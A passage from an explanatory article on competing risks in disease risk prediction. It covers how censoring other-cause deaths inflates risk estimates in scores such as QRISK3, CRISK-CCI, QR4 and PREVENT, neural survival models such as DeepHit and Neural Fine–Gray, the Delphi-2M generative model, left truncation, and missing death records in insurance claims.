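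Both versions were better calibrated than QRISK3 against Aalen–Johansen estimates. CRISK-CCI was the better calibrated of the two and fitted older women very well, but every model still overestimated risk for older men with high predictions. Ranking, measured by the C-index, hardly changed. The C-index was 0.863 with QRISK3 and 0.864 with CRISK-CCI for women, and 0.832 and 0.819 for men. No model scored above 0.62 among people aged 75 to 84, probably because age differences account for much of the models' ability to rank the full population, and these patients are close in age.

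At the 10% threshold, 73,029 women in the test group would qualify for statins under CRISK-CCI, compared with 79,825 under QRISK3. CRISK-CCI selects 6,796 fewer women, including 307 fewer who went on to have an event. That is a rate of 4.5%, compared with 11.1% among all the women QRISK3 selects. If statins prevent a quarter of events, switching from QRISK3 to CRISK-CCI lowers the number of women who must take them to prevent one event from 36.1 to 34.2. For men, the number falls from 38.8 to 38.1 at the 10% threshold but rises from 26.5 to 27.1 at a 20% threshold.

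These changes are modest given how large the error is in old age. One reason is that age dominates the score. Livingstone and colleagues note that under current thresholds, statins are in effect recommended for all older people, so an 80-year-old with a true risk of 22% gets the same offer as one with a predicted risk of 30%. Decisions change only for people near the threshold, who are younger. Women who qualified for treatment only under QRISK3 had an average age of 63, while those who qualified only under CRISK-CCI had an average age of 58 and were twice as likely to smoke.

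The comparison also favours the new models somewhat, because Livingstone and colleagues built and tested them on the same database, while QRISK3 was developed on a different one. Many patients left their practice during the study, and the researchers censored them without knowing whether their later risk was similar to that of patients who stayed.

### How large the overestimate is

Jeanselme and his co-authors Brian Tom and Jessica Barrett derived a formula for the size of the error. It assumes that each person has two hidden times. $T_1$ is when the disease would appear if nothing else happened first, and $T_2$ is when the person would die of another cause. Only the earlier one occurs.

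An analyst who censors deaths estimates $P(T_1<t)$, the probability that the disease time falls before $t$. The cumulative incidence is $P(T_1<t,\ T_1<T_2)$, because the disease must also come before death. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the people whose disease time falls before $t$ but who die before they reach it. Dividing by the analyst's estimate gives the relative overestimate:

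$$\frac{P(T_1<t)-P(T_1<t,\ T_1<T_2)}{P(T_1<t)}=\frac{P(T_1<t,\ T_2<T_1)}{P(T_1<t)}=P(T_2<T_1\mid T_1<t)$$

In words, it is the probability that death came first, among people whose disease time falls before $t$.

In the constant-rate example, with a disease hazard of 0.05 a year and a death hazard of 0.15, 221 out of 1,000 people would get the disease within five years if none died first. Of these, 63 die before getting it and 158 get it. The relative overestimate is 63/221, or 29%, which matches (22.1 − 15.8)/22.1.

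The error grows with the length of the prediction, since a later disease time leaves more room for death to come first:

| Horizon | Risk with deaths censored | Cumulative incidence | Relative overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.9% | 4.5% | 7% |
| 5 years | 22.1% | 15.8% | 29% |
| 10 years | 39.3% | 21.6% | 45% |
| 30 years | 77.7% | 24.9% | 68% |

Death rates this high are unusual among people who see a doctor about cholesterol. When the disease is uncommon and the death rate is steady, the relative overestimate is roughly half the risk of dying of something else during the period. This is because cases of the disease are spread evenly over the period, so about half of these deaths happen before a typical case would. If 5% of a group die of other causes within ten years, the relative overestimate is about 2.5%. If 20% do, it is about 10%, so a true risk of 27% becomes a prediction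 of 30%.

Jeanselme and his co-authors suggest that doctors could keep existing scores and multiply each prediction by the probability of not having a competing event. Taken literally, this would overcorrect. In the example, the chance of surviving five years is 47.2% if death is the only possible event. Multiplying 22.1% by that chance gives 10.4%, well below the true 15.8%. The right multiplier is 71%, the probability that death does not come before the disease.

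### Unequal death rates and unequal error

Suppose two groups have the same disease hazard, 0.05 a year, but the death hazard is 0.15 in the first and 0.03 in the second. A score that censors deaths gives everyone a five-year risk of 22.1%. The true risk is 15.8% in the first group and 20.6% in the second, so the overestimate is 29% of the predicted risk in the first group and 7% in the second. If doctors treat patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they would treat both groups, although only the second has a true risk above 20%.

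Jeanselme and his co-authors call the difference between the two overestimates, here 22 percentage points, a fairness gap. They point out that a more flexible model cannot close this gap if it still treats deaths as censored. A neural network that estimated the disease hazard perfectly would still predict 22.1% for both groups.

Who is harmed depends on how the score is used. If treatment is plentiful, the group with more deaths gets too many pills. If places on a prevention programme are scarce and go to those with the highest scores, that group gets more than its share, and people with a higher true risk miss out.

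### The two times that nobody observes together

No record contains both $T_1$ and $T_2$ for the same person. A death certificate can show when a patient died of cancer, but not when that patient would otherwise have had a heart attack. The formula is true of $P(T_1<t)$ however the two times are related. But an analyst who censors deaths estimates that probability correctly only under the independence assumption, which no data can test.

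For instance, if nobody who died within five years would otherwise have fallen ill in that time, the formula gives an overestimate of zero, but the analyst would still report 22.1% instead of 15.8%. The 29% reliably measures how far the censored estimate exceeds the cumulative incidence, since anyone can calculate both from the two hazards. Reading it as the share of future patients who died before they could fall ill requires the risks of death and illness to be independent.

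### Testing the formula on simulated patients

To see whether real models behave as the formula predicts, Jeanselme and his co-authors generated 25 datasets of 30,000 people each. Every person had ten characteristics and belonged to one of two groups of about equal size. Each characteristic's effect on the hazards differed between the groups. They compared Fine–Gray and three neural networks (Neural Fine–Gray, DeepHit and DeSurv). They trained each model twice, first with the competing event labelled as such and then with it labelled as censoring, which turns Fine–Gray into an ordinary Cox model.

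The gap between each pair of models was close to the theoretical value. At the last event time, the typical difference from theory ranged from 0.009 for Fine–Gray to 0.024 for DeSurv, where 1 represents a 100% overestimate. The differences were larger at the median event time, from 0.027 to 0.159, because risks were still small and their ratios unstable. The networks were more flexible, but this did not remove the overestimate.

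The results for the gap between groups were less consistent. At the last event time, the typical difference was 0.022 for DeSurv, 0.076 for Fine–Gray and 0.119 for DeepHit. The researchers conclude that neural networks follow the theory better than the less flexible Fine–Gray model, which was true of DeSurv but not of DeepHit.

The simulation cannot test whether the times to the two events are independent. For each person, the program drew one event time from the combined hazard and then chose which event had happened, so no one had a time for the other event. The researchers calculated the theoretical values as if the two times were independent.

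### What happened with the Framingham data

The Framingham Heart Study has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and earlier researchers built a well-known ten-year heart score from it. Jeanselme and his co-authors used measurements from the first appointment of 4,434 participants, whom the study followed for more than 20 years. Among those aged 50 or over, 25.6% died of other causes without cardiovascular disease, compared with 11.0% of younger participants. Cardiovascular disease was also twice as common in the older group, at 36.0% against 17.7%. (The paper's text gives 40.0% for the older group, but only the 36.0% in its table is consistent with the other outcomes.)

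The researchers measured ranking with a C-index and accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A lower Brier score is better. In each cell below, the first figure comes from the model that counted deaths and the second from the otherwise identical model that censored them.

| Model | C-index, 10 years | Brier score, 1 year | Brier score, 10 years |
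|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Fine–Gray | 0.830 / 0.829 | 0.019 / 0.032 | 0.077 / 0.077 |
| DeepHit | 0.801 / 0.789 | 0.020 / 0.023 | 0.081 / 0.085 |
| DeSurv | 0.765 / 0.789 | 0.029 / 0.026 | 0.098 / 0.138 |
| Fine–Gray / Cox | 0.806 / 0.809 | 0.034 / 0.033 | 0.085 / 0.084 |

Counting deaths barely changed the ranking in the best model. Fine–Gray did no better than Cox on any of these measures, which the researchers attribute to the rigid assumptions the two share. They also write that accuracy improved consistently in the neural networks, but DeSurv's one-year Brier score got worse.

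According to the formula, the benefit of counting deaths should grow with the horizon, but in the best model, Neural Fine–Gray, it was largest at one year and zero at ten. Cardiovascular disease made up 93.5% of the first events recorded in year one and 69.4% of those recorded by year ten, so the censoring model had few early deaths to handle incorrectly. The one-year improvement therefore probably comes from some other difference between the two trained networks.

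The lack of a gain at ten years, however, is weak evidence against the theory, because the Brier score is insensitive to this kind of error. Adding two percentage points to every prediction of a well-calibrated model raises its Brier score by 0.02 squared, or 0.0004, which disappears when the score is rounded to three decimals. Comparing average predicted risk directly with the Aalen–Johansen estimate, as in the Swedish kidney study, would have been more informative.

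At five years, counting deaths lowered the Brier score by 0.004 for participants aged 50 or over and 0.001 for younger ones, and by 0.004 for men and 0.001 for women. These differences between groups are also about as large as their variation across the five test samples. They fit the theory, but the groups with the larger improvement also had about twice as much cardiovascular disease, so any change in the model could affect their scores more.

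Finally, the researchers applied a treatment threshold of 10% to participants over 40. Switching to the model that counted other-cause deaths meant that 1.8% of them no longer qualified for a statin and had no cardiovascular event, while a further 0.2% no longer qualified but later developed cardiovascular disease. Counting the first group as overtreated is a broad definition, since 88 of every 100 people with a true risk of 12% will also have no event. The excess treatment was 3.5 times larger for men than for women. Other-cause deaths were only slightly more common in men (18.9% against 16.8%), so much of that ratio may reflect how many men had predictions close to 10%.

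### Which scores now count other deaths

Several newer scores treat death from other causes as a competing event.

| Score | Death from other causes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK3 | Censored | NICE guideline |
| CRISK and CRISK-CCI | Competing event (Fine–Gray) | Research models |
| QR4 | Competing event (cause-specific hazards) | Proposed successor to QRISK3 |
| SCORE2 and SCORE2-OP | Competing event | European scores for ages 40–69 and 70 or over |
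| Pooled Cohort Equations | Censored | Earlier US guidelines |
| PREVENT | Competing event (cause-specific hazards) | US guidelines of 2025 and 2026 |

NICE has kept QRISK3 in its guideline. In October 2025 it removed a reference to the online version because health professionals should not use that version for direct patient care, according to the guideline's change log, *Update information*.

*Development and validation of a new algorithm for improved cardiovascular risk prediction*, by Hippisley-Cox, Coupland and colleagues, presents QR4, a newer score from the developers of QRISK3. It was developed on data from 9.98 million people and tested on data from 6.79 million. QR4 adds risk factors such as lung disease, Down's syndrome and four types of cancer. Some of these show how a factor can raise the cardiovascular hazard but lower the cardiovascular risk, because it raises the hazard of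 other death much more. In a 39-year-old woman, for example, lung cancer multiplies the cardiovascular hazard by 3.5 and the hazard of other death by about 50. The new risk factors raise the predicted ten-year risk at younger ages but lower it at older ages, where more patients die of something else first.

QR4 was well calibrated in England, while QRISK3 overestimated the risk of people with high predictions. Replacing QRISK3 with QR4 moved 81,146 people in the English test group of 3.2 million below the 10% threshold and 3,554 above it. Most of the downward shift seems to come from fitting the score to newer data rather than from accounting for competing deaths. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues also fitted a model that used the QRISK3 risk factors and still ignored competing deaths. Compared with that model, QR4 moved only 12,791 people down and 4,068 up.

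In the United States, the PREVENT equations have replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations. *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* reports that they were developed and tested in 6.6 million adults and adjust for death from other causes. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, the 2026 US cholesterol guideline uses PREVENT to recommend treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and considers it reasonable from 3%. For people aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is below 3%, a statin is still reasonable if their 30-year risk is at least 10%.

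The thresholds are lower partly because PREVENT predicts lower risks. Its estimates are 40% to 50% below those of the older equations, according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), a pocket version of the guideline. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* notes that the difference increases with age. Counting deaths from other causes would produce that pattern, but it cannot account for most of the difference. By the rule of thumb above, predictions would fall by only about 10% even for a group in which one person in five dies of other causes within ten years.

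The number of people eligible for statins has risen despite the more accurate score. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports an increase of nearly 25 million US adults, mostly middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised 30-year risk. How a score handles death from other causes matters much more over 30 years, since the prediction for a 59-year-old runs to age 89.

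### When the causes of death differ

A score that accounts for competing deaths can still be wrong in a population where people die at different rates or of different causes. In *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations*, Harris, Bilker and Hennessy (2026) argue that this may explain why PREVENT underestimates cardiovascular risk in Black patients and disadvantaged groups. PREVENT combines all non-cardiovascular deaths into one category. Cancer shares risk factors such as smoking with heart disease, while overdose and suicide depend largely on things the score does not measure. A model fitted where cancer is the main cause of these deaths may therefore predict the wrong death hazard for groups with many overdoses, and adjusting its baseline will not correct the error.

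The mechanism is plausible, but it seems unlikely to produce an underestimate. Harris and colleagues describe these groups as having the highest burden of non-cardiovascular death. If PREVENT predicts too few of those deaths, it removes too few people from the group at risk, and its cardiovascular predictions should be too high. In the constant-rate example, a model that assumed a death hazard of 0.15 when the true one was 0.30 would predict a risk of 15.8% when the true risk was 11.8%. The mechanism would produce an underestimate only if PREVENT predicted too many deaths in these groups.

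The size of the error also counts against the argument. In a study of 2.5 million US veterans that Harris and colleagues cite, observed risk among Black veterans rose 29% faster than predicted risk. A mistaken death hazard could cause a shortfall that large on its own only if the model predicted that about four in ten would die of other causes within ten years and none did. A simpler explanation, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge as an alternative, is a higher cardiovascular hazard that the score's risk factors do not capture.

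Their objection to the way other researchers have tested PREVENT is stronger. A study of 406,230 patients at Duke University's health system compared the predictions with Kaplan–Meier estimates. Those estimates are inflated, so a score that correctly allows for death will appear to underestimate risk, most of all in the groups with the most deaths. The opposite happened with the kidney equation, where censoring deaths in both the model and the test made a poor prediction look accurate. The veterans study used cumulative incidence and still found an underestimate for Black patients, so the choice of method cannot fully explain the error. Harris and colleagues propose splitting the competing deaths into at least cancer and everything else, which would show how much of the remaining error comes from the mix of causes of death.

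## Neural networks and generative models trained on disease histories

A heart risk score that splits deaths by cause has to predict at least three outcomes. With the regression methods described so far, an analyst fits a separate model for each outcome and combines the hazards. A neural network can learn all the outcomes together, along with interactions between risk factors that nobody specified. Its developers still have to label deaths as events, because a network that treats them as censored overestimates risk much as a Cox model does.

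### DeepHit

A widely used design comes from Lee, Zame and colleagues, in *DeepHit*, a conference paper of 2018. The network divides time into intervals, such as months, and outputs one probability for each combination of event and interval. All these probabilities add up to one. With yearly intervals, the output for one patient might look like this:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Later | Total |
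|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Death without the disease | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 |

The cumulative incidence of the disease by the end of year 2 is 0.05 + 0.06, or 11%. One part of the network processes the patient's characteristics, and a separate branch for each event turns the result into scores. A softmax function then converts the scores from all the branches into positive numbers that add up to one, so the combined risk of the two events can never exceed 100%.

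During training, the network adjusts its weights to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Write $y_{k,s}$ for the probability of event $k$ in interval $s$, and $F_k(s)$ for the sum of those probabilities up to $s$. If patient $i$, with characteristics $x_i$, leaves the data in interval $s_i$, the main part of DeepHit's loss is

$$L_1=-\sum_{i\ \text{with event }k_i}\log y_{k_i,s_i}(x_i)\;-\sum_{i\ \text{censored}}\log\Big(1-\sum_k F_k(s_i\mid x_i)\Big)$$

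If the patient in the table gets the disease in year 2, he adds −log 0.06, or 2.8, to the loss, which the network can reduce only by raising the probability it gives to disease in that year. If he is lost to follow-up at the end of year 2, he adds −log(1 − 0.11 − 0.22), or 0.4, and the network can reduce this by moving probability from the first two years to any later interval, for either event.

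If a man dies in year 2 and the analyst labels him as censored, the loss falls when the network gives him a higher probability of disease in later years.

Lee and colleagues assume that every patient eventually has exactly one of the events, so the last interval must cover all time after follow-up ends. The data do not determine how to divide the probability in that interval between disease and death, but the risks within follow-up do not depend on this division. Lee and colleagues also assume that censoring is completely random, which is stronger than the usual assumption and rarely true of patients who stop coming to a clinic.

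DeepHit's loss has a second part, which penalises predictions that put patients in the wrong order:

$$L_2=\alpha\sum_k\sum_{(i,j)}\exp\left(-\frac{F_k(s_i\mid x_i)-F_k(s_i\mid x_j)}{\sigma}\right)$$

The inner sum covers pairs in which patient $i$ had event $k$ at time $s_i$ and patient $j$ remained in follow-up without any event beyond $s_i$. The penalty is small if patient $i$ had the higher predicted risk at that time. The analyst chooses $\alpha$, which sets the weight of this part, and $\sigma$, which controls how steeply the penalty rises.

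This sum leaves out pairs in which patient $j$ died before patient $i$ had the event. In the kidney example, it would therefore add no penalty for ranking the 82-year-old, who died in year 1, above the 60-year-old, who later started dialysis. A C-index that censors deaths would not penalize this ranking either.

### Neural Fine–Gray

DeepHit's risks rise in steps, one per interval. Jeanselme, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Fine-Gray*, obtain smooth curves by writing the cumulative incidence of event $r$ as a product:

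$$F_r(t\mid x)=B_r(x)\times\left[1-\exp\left(-t\,M_r(t,x)\right)\right]$$

$B_r$ is the probability that event $r$ is the one that eventually happens, and a softmax makes these probabilities add up to one. The part in square brackets is the probability that event $r$ has happened by time $t$, given that it is the one that eventually happens. $M_r$ is a monotonic network, whose output can only rise with time. Jeanselme and colleagues ensure this by squaring all its weights, so that none is negative. The cumulative incidence therefore never falls. The risks of all the events also never add up to more than one, which separate Fine–Gray models cannot guarantee.

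The constant-rate example is a special case in which $B$ is 0.25 for the disease and $M$ is always 0.20, the sum of the two hazards. At five years this gives 0.25 × (1 − e⁻¹), or 15.8%, as before.

The loss has the same two parts as DeepHit's $L_1$, except that a patient with an event contributes the slope of the curve at the time of the event instead of the probability that the event falls in a given interval. Software can calculate this slope exactly. DeSurv, a similar network, learns the slope and must integrate it numerically to get the curve, which takes many more calculations.

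The benefit of Neural Fine–Gray over ordinary regression depended on the amount of data. Among 312 patients with a liver disease, its Brier score at the median event time was 0.140, clearly worse than the 0.103 of a standard Fine–Gray model. It did slightly better than the standard model among 4,434 Framingham participants (0.095 against 0.099), and better by a wider margin among 658,354 women with breast cancer (0.069 against 0.081).

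Accounting for deaths lowered many predictions, as it did in Jeanselme's later work on the Framingham data. Among participants aged 50 or over, it moved the predicted risk from above 10% to below 10% for 251 people who had no event within ten years and 33 who did. Those 33 are about 12% of everyone who moved down (probably a little less, since the comparison leaves out censored patients), so the whole group may still have belonged above the treatment threshold.

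### Which models win

Developers usually test a new network on a few datasets they chose themselves, and often report only a C-index. Two benchmarks from 2026 compare the models under the same conditions.

Sierra and colleagues tested three regression models, a random survival forest (an average of many decision trees), DeSurv and DeepHit on five datasets of 418 to 50,000 patients. DeSurv had the best integrated Brier score (the Brier score averaged over time) on three of the five datasets, and DeepHit often came last. The regression models remained competitive, and a Fine–Gray model with a penalty on large coefficients scored highest on one version of the C-index in the two largest datasets.

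The results for death from breast cancer among 1,936 patients show how much the ranking depends on the measure. The five-year AUC is the chance that a patient who has had the event by five years received a higher predicted risk than one who has not.

| Model | Integrated Brier score (lower is better) | AUC at five years | C-index over 21 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific Cox | 0.155 | 0.706 | 0.653 |
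| Fine–Gray | 0.154 | 0.716 | 0.660 |
| Penalised Fine–Gray | 0.155 | 0.719 | 0.665 |
| Random survival forest | 0.155 | 0.738 | 0.646 |
| DeSurv | 0.152 | 0.738 | 0.679 |
| DeepHit | 0.156 | 0.728 | 0.626 |

The forest ties for first place at five years and ranks fifth over the whole period. The Brier scores are so close that their confidence intervals overlap, partly because Sierra and colleagues tuned every model with adjustable settings to optimize that score. Models with similar averages still made different predictions for the same person. The regression models agreed almost perfectly, while DeepHit often placed a patient at a different level of risk.

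DeepHit's poor results could come from its network or from its loss. Alberge, Varoquaux and Abécassis (2026), in *The Loss or the Architecture?*, separated the two by training four networks with each of three losses. Two of the losses were the likelihood $L_1$ alone and the likelihood with the ranking term. The third treats prediction at a chosen time $\tau$ as a classification problem, in which each patient has had one of the events or is still event-free:

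$$L(\tau)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\sum_k\frac{\mathbf{1}(t_i\le\tau,\ \text{event }k)\,\log F_k(\tau\mid x_i)}{G(t_i)}+\frac{\mathbf{1}(t_i>\tau)\,\log S(\tau\mid x_i)}{G(\tau)}\right]$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which patient $i$ had an event or left the data, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. $G(t)$ is the probability of not having been censored by time $t$. Patients censored before $\tau$ drop out of the sum, and dividing by $G$ applies inverse probability of censoring weighting to the others. Training repeats this for many values of $\tau$.

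The weighted loss had a better integrated Brier score than either of the other losses on all ten datasets with competing events, and on ten more with a single type of event. The choice of loss had about twice the effect of the choice of network with competing events (0.053 against 0.027), and about the same effect with a single type of event (0.072 against 0.086). Compared with giving every patient the Aalen–Johansen estimate for the whole group, DeepHit's own network reduced the integrated Brier score by a median of 26% with the weighted loss and 12% with its original loss.

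The best-scoring method combined the weighted loss with recent general-purpose neural networks for tabular data, which were not designed for survival analysis. It beat every published neural network for competing events that Alberge and colleagues tested, and matched or beat boosted decision trees that used the same loss.

The C-index barely changed with the loss or the network, so a developer who reported it alone would have concluded that the choice of loss made no difference. Tuning the models with the ranking term for the C-index raised the index by a median of only 0.0018, while the integrated Brier score worsened by 0.0117.

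However, the test may have favoured the winning loss. The integrated Brier score uses the same kind of censoring weights as that loss, so its training resembled the test more closely than training with the other losses did. Sierra and colleagues warn against comparisons of this sort, which can favour a model by construction. The two calibration measures that Alberge and colleagues calculated do not resolve the question, because the weighted loss was the best of the three losses on one measure and the worst on the other.

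### When a plain classifier is enough

If nobody is censored before $\tau$, every weight in that loss equals one, so it reduces to the loss of an ordinary classifier. Some researchers therefore argue that survival models are unnecessary when follow-up is complete. Hospital stays are the clearest case, because staff record what happens to each patient until discharge or death.

Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A comparison of modeling approaches for static and dynamic prediction*, using data from the University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium. They tried to predict which patients with a catheter in a large vein would get a bloodstream infection from it within seven days. Of 30,862 catheter episodes from 2012 and 2013, 404 (1.3%) led to an infection within seven days. The competing events were death or the start of palliative care, and discharge or catheter removal.

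Gao and colleagues fitted each model to a random two-thirds of the admissions, tested it on the rest and repeated this 100 times. The logistic model predicted infection or no infection, with deaths and discharges counted as "no infection". The multinomial model had separate classes for the competing events.

| Model | AUC | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.706 | 1.01 |
| Multinomial logistic | 0.713 | 1.01 |
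| Cause-specific hazards | 0.721 | 1.05 |
| Fine–Gray | 0.718 | 1.01 |
| Cox, competing events censored | 0.656 | 0.58 |

The simple classifiers did about as well as the survival models that accounted for competing events. With complete follow-up, the cumulative incidence is the proportion of patients who get the infection, which a logistic model estimates for each combination of characteristics.

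The Cox model predicted an average risk of about 2.2% when the true figure was 1.3%. It also ranked patients less accurately, which hardly happened with the kidney and heart scores. This is probably because patients leave hospital at very different speeds. A patient with a daily infection rate of 0.4% who goes home after two days has a risk of about 0.8%, while one with a rate of 0.3% who stays all seven days has a risk of about 2.1%. A Cox model that censors discharges still ranks the first patient as higher risk.

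The prediction horizon also matters. Gao and colleagues cite a review of 16 earlier models for these infections, 13 of which were classifiers. Only one of the 16 had a fixed horizon. The others predicted infection at any time during the admission, so their predicted risks depended on how long each patient stayed.

### Classifiers and patients who drop out

A classifier needs a label for every patient, but a patient lost to follow-up in year 2 has no known label at year 5. *Comparison of static and dynamic random forests models for EHR data* (2024), a companion to the Leuven study, therefore favors survival or competing-risk models when there is censoring.

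Suppose that patients in the constant-rate example, with a disease hazard of 0.05 and a death hazard of 0.15, also move away at a rate of 0.10 a year for reasons unrelated to their health. The true five-year risk is still 15.8%, but by year 5 the records show the disease in only 12.9% of patients, and 25.9% have moved away before any event.

If the analyst labels patients who moved away as "no disease", a perfect classifier will predict 12.9% on average, which is too low because some of them fell ill after moving. If the analyst leaves them out, it will predict 17.5%, which is too high. Patients who fall ill in year 1 have less time to move away first than those who stay healthy for all five years, so the remaining patients include too large a share of cases.

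The weights correct for patients who move away. The chance of not having moved away by year 4 is 67%, so a patient who falls ill at that point counts as 1.49 patients. One who is still event-free at year 5 counts as 1.65. The weighted average is 15.8%. The correction depends on estimating correctly who moves away, and it fails if patients leave for health reasons that the records do not show.

Classifiers remain common in studies with long and uneven follow-up. *ITU-DESC* (2026) presents a dementia score built with data from UK Biobank, which recruited about 500,000 British volunteers between 2006 and 2010. The study counted participants who died without a dementia diagnosis as non-cases. That label is correct for cumulative incidence, but a classifier without a fixed horizon does not account for how long each person was observed. The paper cautions against comparing its results with the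 14-year performance of an earlier score that accounted for follow-up time and competing deaths.

### Delphi-2M and the race between events

Generative models work on a larger scale. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained a model called Delphi-2M to continue a person's medical history the way a chatbot continues a text. They adapted it from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Instead of words, Delphi-2M reads which of 1,256 diseases a person has been diagnosed with, their age at each first diagnosis, and their sex, body mass, smoking and drinking. It can predict any of these diseases, or death.

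For each possible next event $i$, the model outputs a daily rate $\lambda_i$. Shmatko and colleagues treat each event as having a random waiting time, and the event with the shortest wait happens next. If $\Lambda$ is the sum of all the rates, event $j$ comes next with probability $\lambda_j/\Lambda$, and the average wait is $1/\Lambda$. If the only possible events were the disease and death from the constant-rate example, the disease would come first with probability 0.05/0.20, or 25%, and the average wait for the first event would be five years.

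After each diagnosis, the possible next events compete again, with new rates. Someone who develops diabetes can still develop heart failure, so these diseases compete only over which comes next. Death is the only competing event in the full sense, because it prevents any later diagnosis.

The loss has one part for which event came next and another for how long it took. If event $j$ comes after a wait of $T$ days, they add up to

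$$-\log\frac{\lambda_j}{\Lambda}-\left(\log\Lambda-\Lambda T\right)=-\log\lambda_j+\Lambda T$$

The first term on the right rewards a high rate for the event that happened. The second penalises the rate of every event, including death, for each day that event did not happen. This is the standard likelihood for cause-specific hazards that stay constant between entries. Since hazards change with age, the researchers inserted artificial "no event" entries at random, about one every five years, so the model could update its rates.

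### How well Delphi-2M predicts

Shmatko and colleagues trained the model on 402,799 UK Biobank participants and validated it on the other 100,639. The AUC, calculated within age groups, averaged 0.76 across diseases for the next event and 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. For death it was 0.97, but that figure needs some caution because, according to the researchers, next-event predictions often follow from an acute illness in the preceding weeks or months.

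A stricter test used records up to a cut-off date, skipped a year and predicted diagnoses in the year after that. The average AUC was 0.69 in UK Biobank and 0.67 among 1.93 million Danes, whose data were not used to train the model. Delphi-2M performed about as well as established scores for heart disease and dementia, but worse than a single blood test for diabetes.

The researchers also cut off about 63,600 histories at age 60 and had the model generate the rest. At ages 70 to 75, the simulated rates of disease in the whole group closely matched the observed ones. Predictions for individuals were much less accurate. In the first year, 17% of the generated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12% to 13% for predictions based on age and sex alone.

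Competing deaths matter again when Delphi-2M's rates are converted into risks. For a one-year risk, Shmatko and colleagues use $1-\exp(-365.25\,\lambda_i)$, which ignores every other event, including death. Over one year this hardly matters unless the patient is close to death. Using the formula over ten years would repeat the mistake of censoring deaths, even if every rate were correct. To estimate a long-term risk, the user can generate many complete futures for one patient and calculate the proportion that contain the disease. If the true risk is 15.8%, 10,000 futures will give an estimate within about 0.7 percentage points of it 19 times out of 20.

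Nissen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, developed this approach for patients whose records may also break off. Their network treats dropping out as another possible next event, so some simulated futures end early. They therefore apply the Aalen–Johansen estimator to the 10,000 futures, as they would to a real group of patients. Simulating more futures reduces random error but does not correct errors in the rates the network has learned.

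Nissen and colleagues tested the method on artificial patients, for whom they could calculate the true survival curves. When the models could use part of a patient's history, the curves from the best version of the method had 62% to 84% less error than those from the best competing method. The competitors included versions of DeepHit. The advantage was smaller and less consistent for predictions made without any history. It may also be smaller on real records, because the artificial patients moved from one health state to the next in regular steps, which is the kind of process the network learns to imitate.

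### Participants who had to survive to enrolment

Delphi-2M's training histories begin at birth, but most participants joined UK Biobank between the ages of 40 and 70, so the data exclude anyone who died before they could enrol. Statisticians call this left truncation. As a result, the model learns death rates for middle age that are far below those of the British population, an effect Shmatko and colleagues call "immortality bias".

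Suppose 100 people join a study at age 50, ten of them die before 60, and another 100 people join at age 60. The risk of dying between those ages is 10%. Dividing the ten deaths by all 200 participants gives 5%, which is too low because the second group could not have died in the study before joining it.

Delayed entry is the usual correction. The analyst counts people as at risk only from the age they enrolled, so the second group contributes nothing before 60. In the Aalen–Johansen estimator, this changes only the number at risk at each age. The method assumes that people who enrol at 60 have the same hazards as 60-year-olds who enrolled earlier. It cannot make volunteers representative of the population, and UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than average.

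To account for delayed entry, Delphi-2M's loss would multiply the death rate only by the days after enrolment. That would correct the death rates but not the rates of deadly diseases. Suppose ten in 1,000 people get a cancer at 55, and eight of them die before they can enrol at 60, leaving two to report it. If another 50 people die from other causes, the cancer appears in 2 of 942 histories, or 0.2% instead of 1%. *Navigating Selection Bias in Genome-wide Association Studies (GWAS)* (2026) describes a similar gap in genetic research, where variants that shorten life are underrepresented among older participants.

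Shmatko and colleagues dealt with a related problem. Smoking, drinking and body mass were recorded at enrolment, which is also when deaths could first appear in the data. A model could therefore learn that recording someone's weight raises their risk of death. To prevent this, the researchers moved these entries by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They acknowledge that this probably weakens the real effects of smoking and weight too. It also does not restore the missing deaths. They consider the model unreliable from age 80 because few participants had reached that age.

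Applying delayed entry to diseases too would solve the problem of the missing cancers, but it discards every diagnosis made before enrolment. *Efficient Cumulative Incidence Estimation in Biobank Studies* (2026) proposes an estimator that keeps these earlier cases. In data on about 250,000 women in UK Biobank, its curves for six cancers were very similar to those of the Aalen–Johansen estimator with delayed entry, and more precise. Another estimator gave curves that were too low because it counts only patients who die during follow-up, and many women live long after a cancer diagnosis.

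## Claims and hospital records that do not show who has died

Every method described so far requires each patient's vital status, meaning whether and when the patient died. Austin and colleagues could follow their heart failure patients through Ontario's death registry. The United States has no complete death registry open to every researcher, so many American studies have to estimate risks without knowing which patients died.

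### How a death disappears from the data

When a member of a health plan dies, the claims stop and the insurer ends the enrolment. The database then shows an end date, as it does for someone who changed jobs and got a new insurer. The main exception is a death in hospital, because the discharge status on the hospital's last claim shows that the patient died. Most deaths happen outside hospital. Young, Irwin and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Out-of-Hospital Death Using Insurance Claims Data*, put the share at 64% for Americans under 65 and 66% for older people.

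The proportion of departures due to death varies between insurance plans. Among 13.4 million adults who left their plans between 2007 and 2018, 5% died within 61 days, according to *An Algorithm to Predict Out-of-Hospital Death Using Insurance Claims Data* (Dasgupta, Pack and colleagues, 2022). The figure is much higher for plans that supplement Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 or over. A preliminary analysis in Opioid Data Lab's *Causal epidemiology considerations and solutions for studies evaluating impact of new opioids* found that 27.6% of people who left such a plan had died within 30 days.

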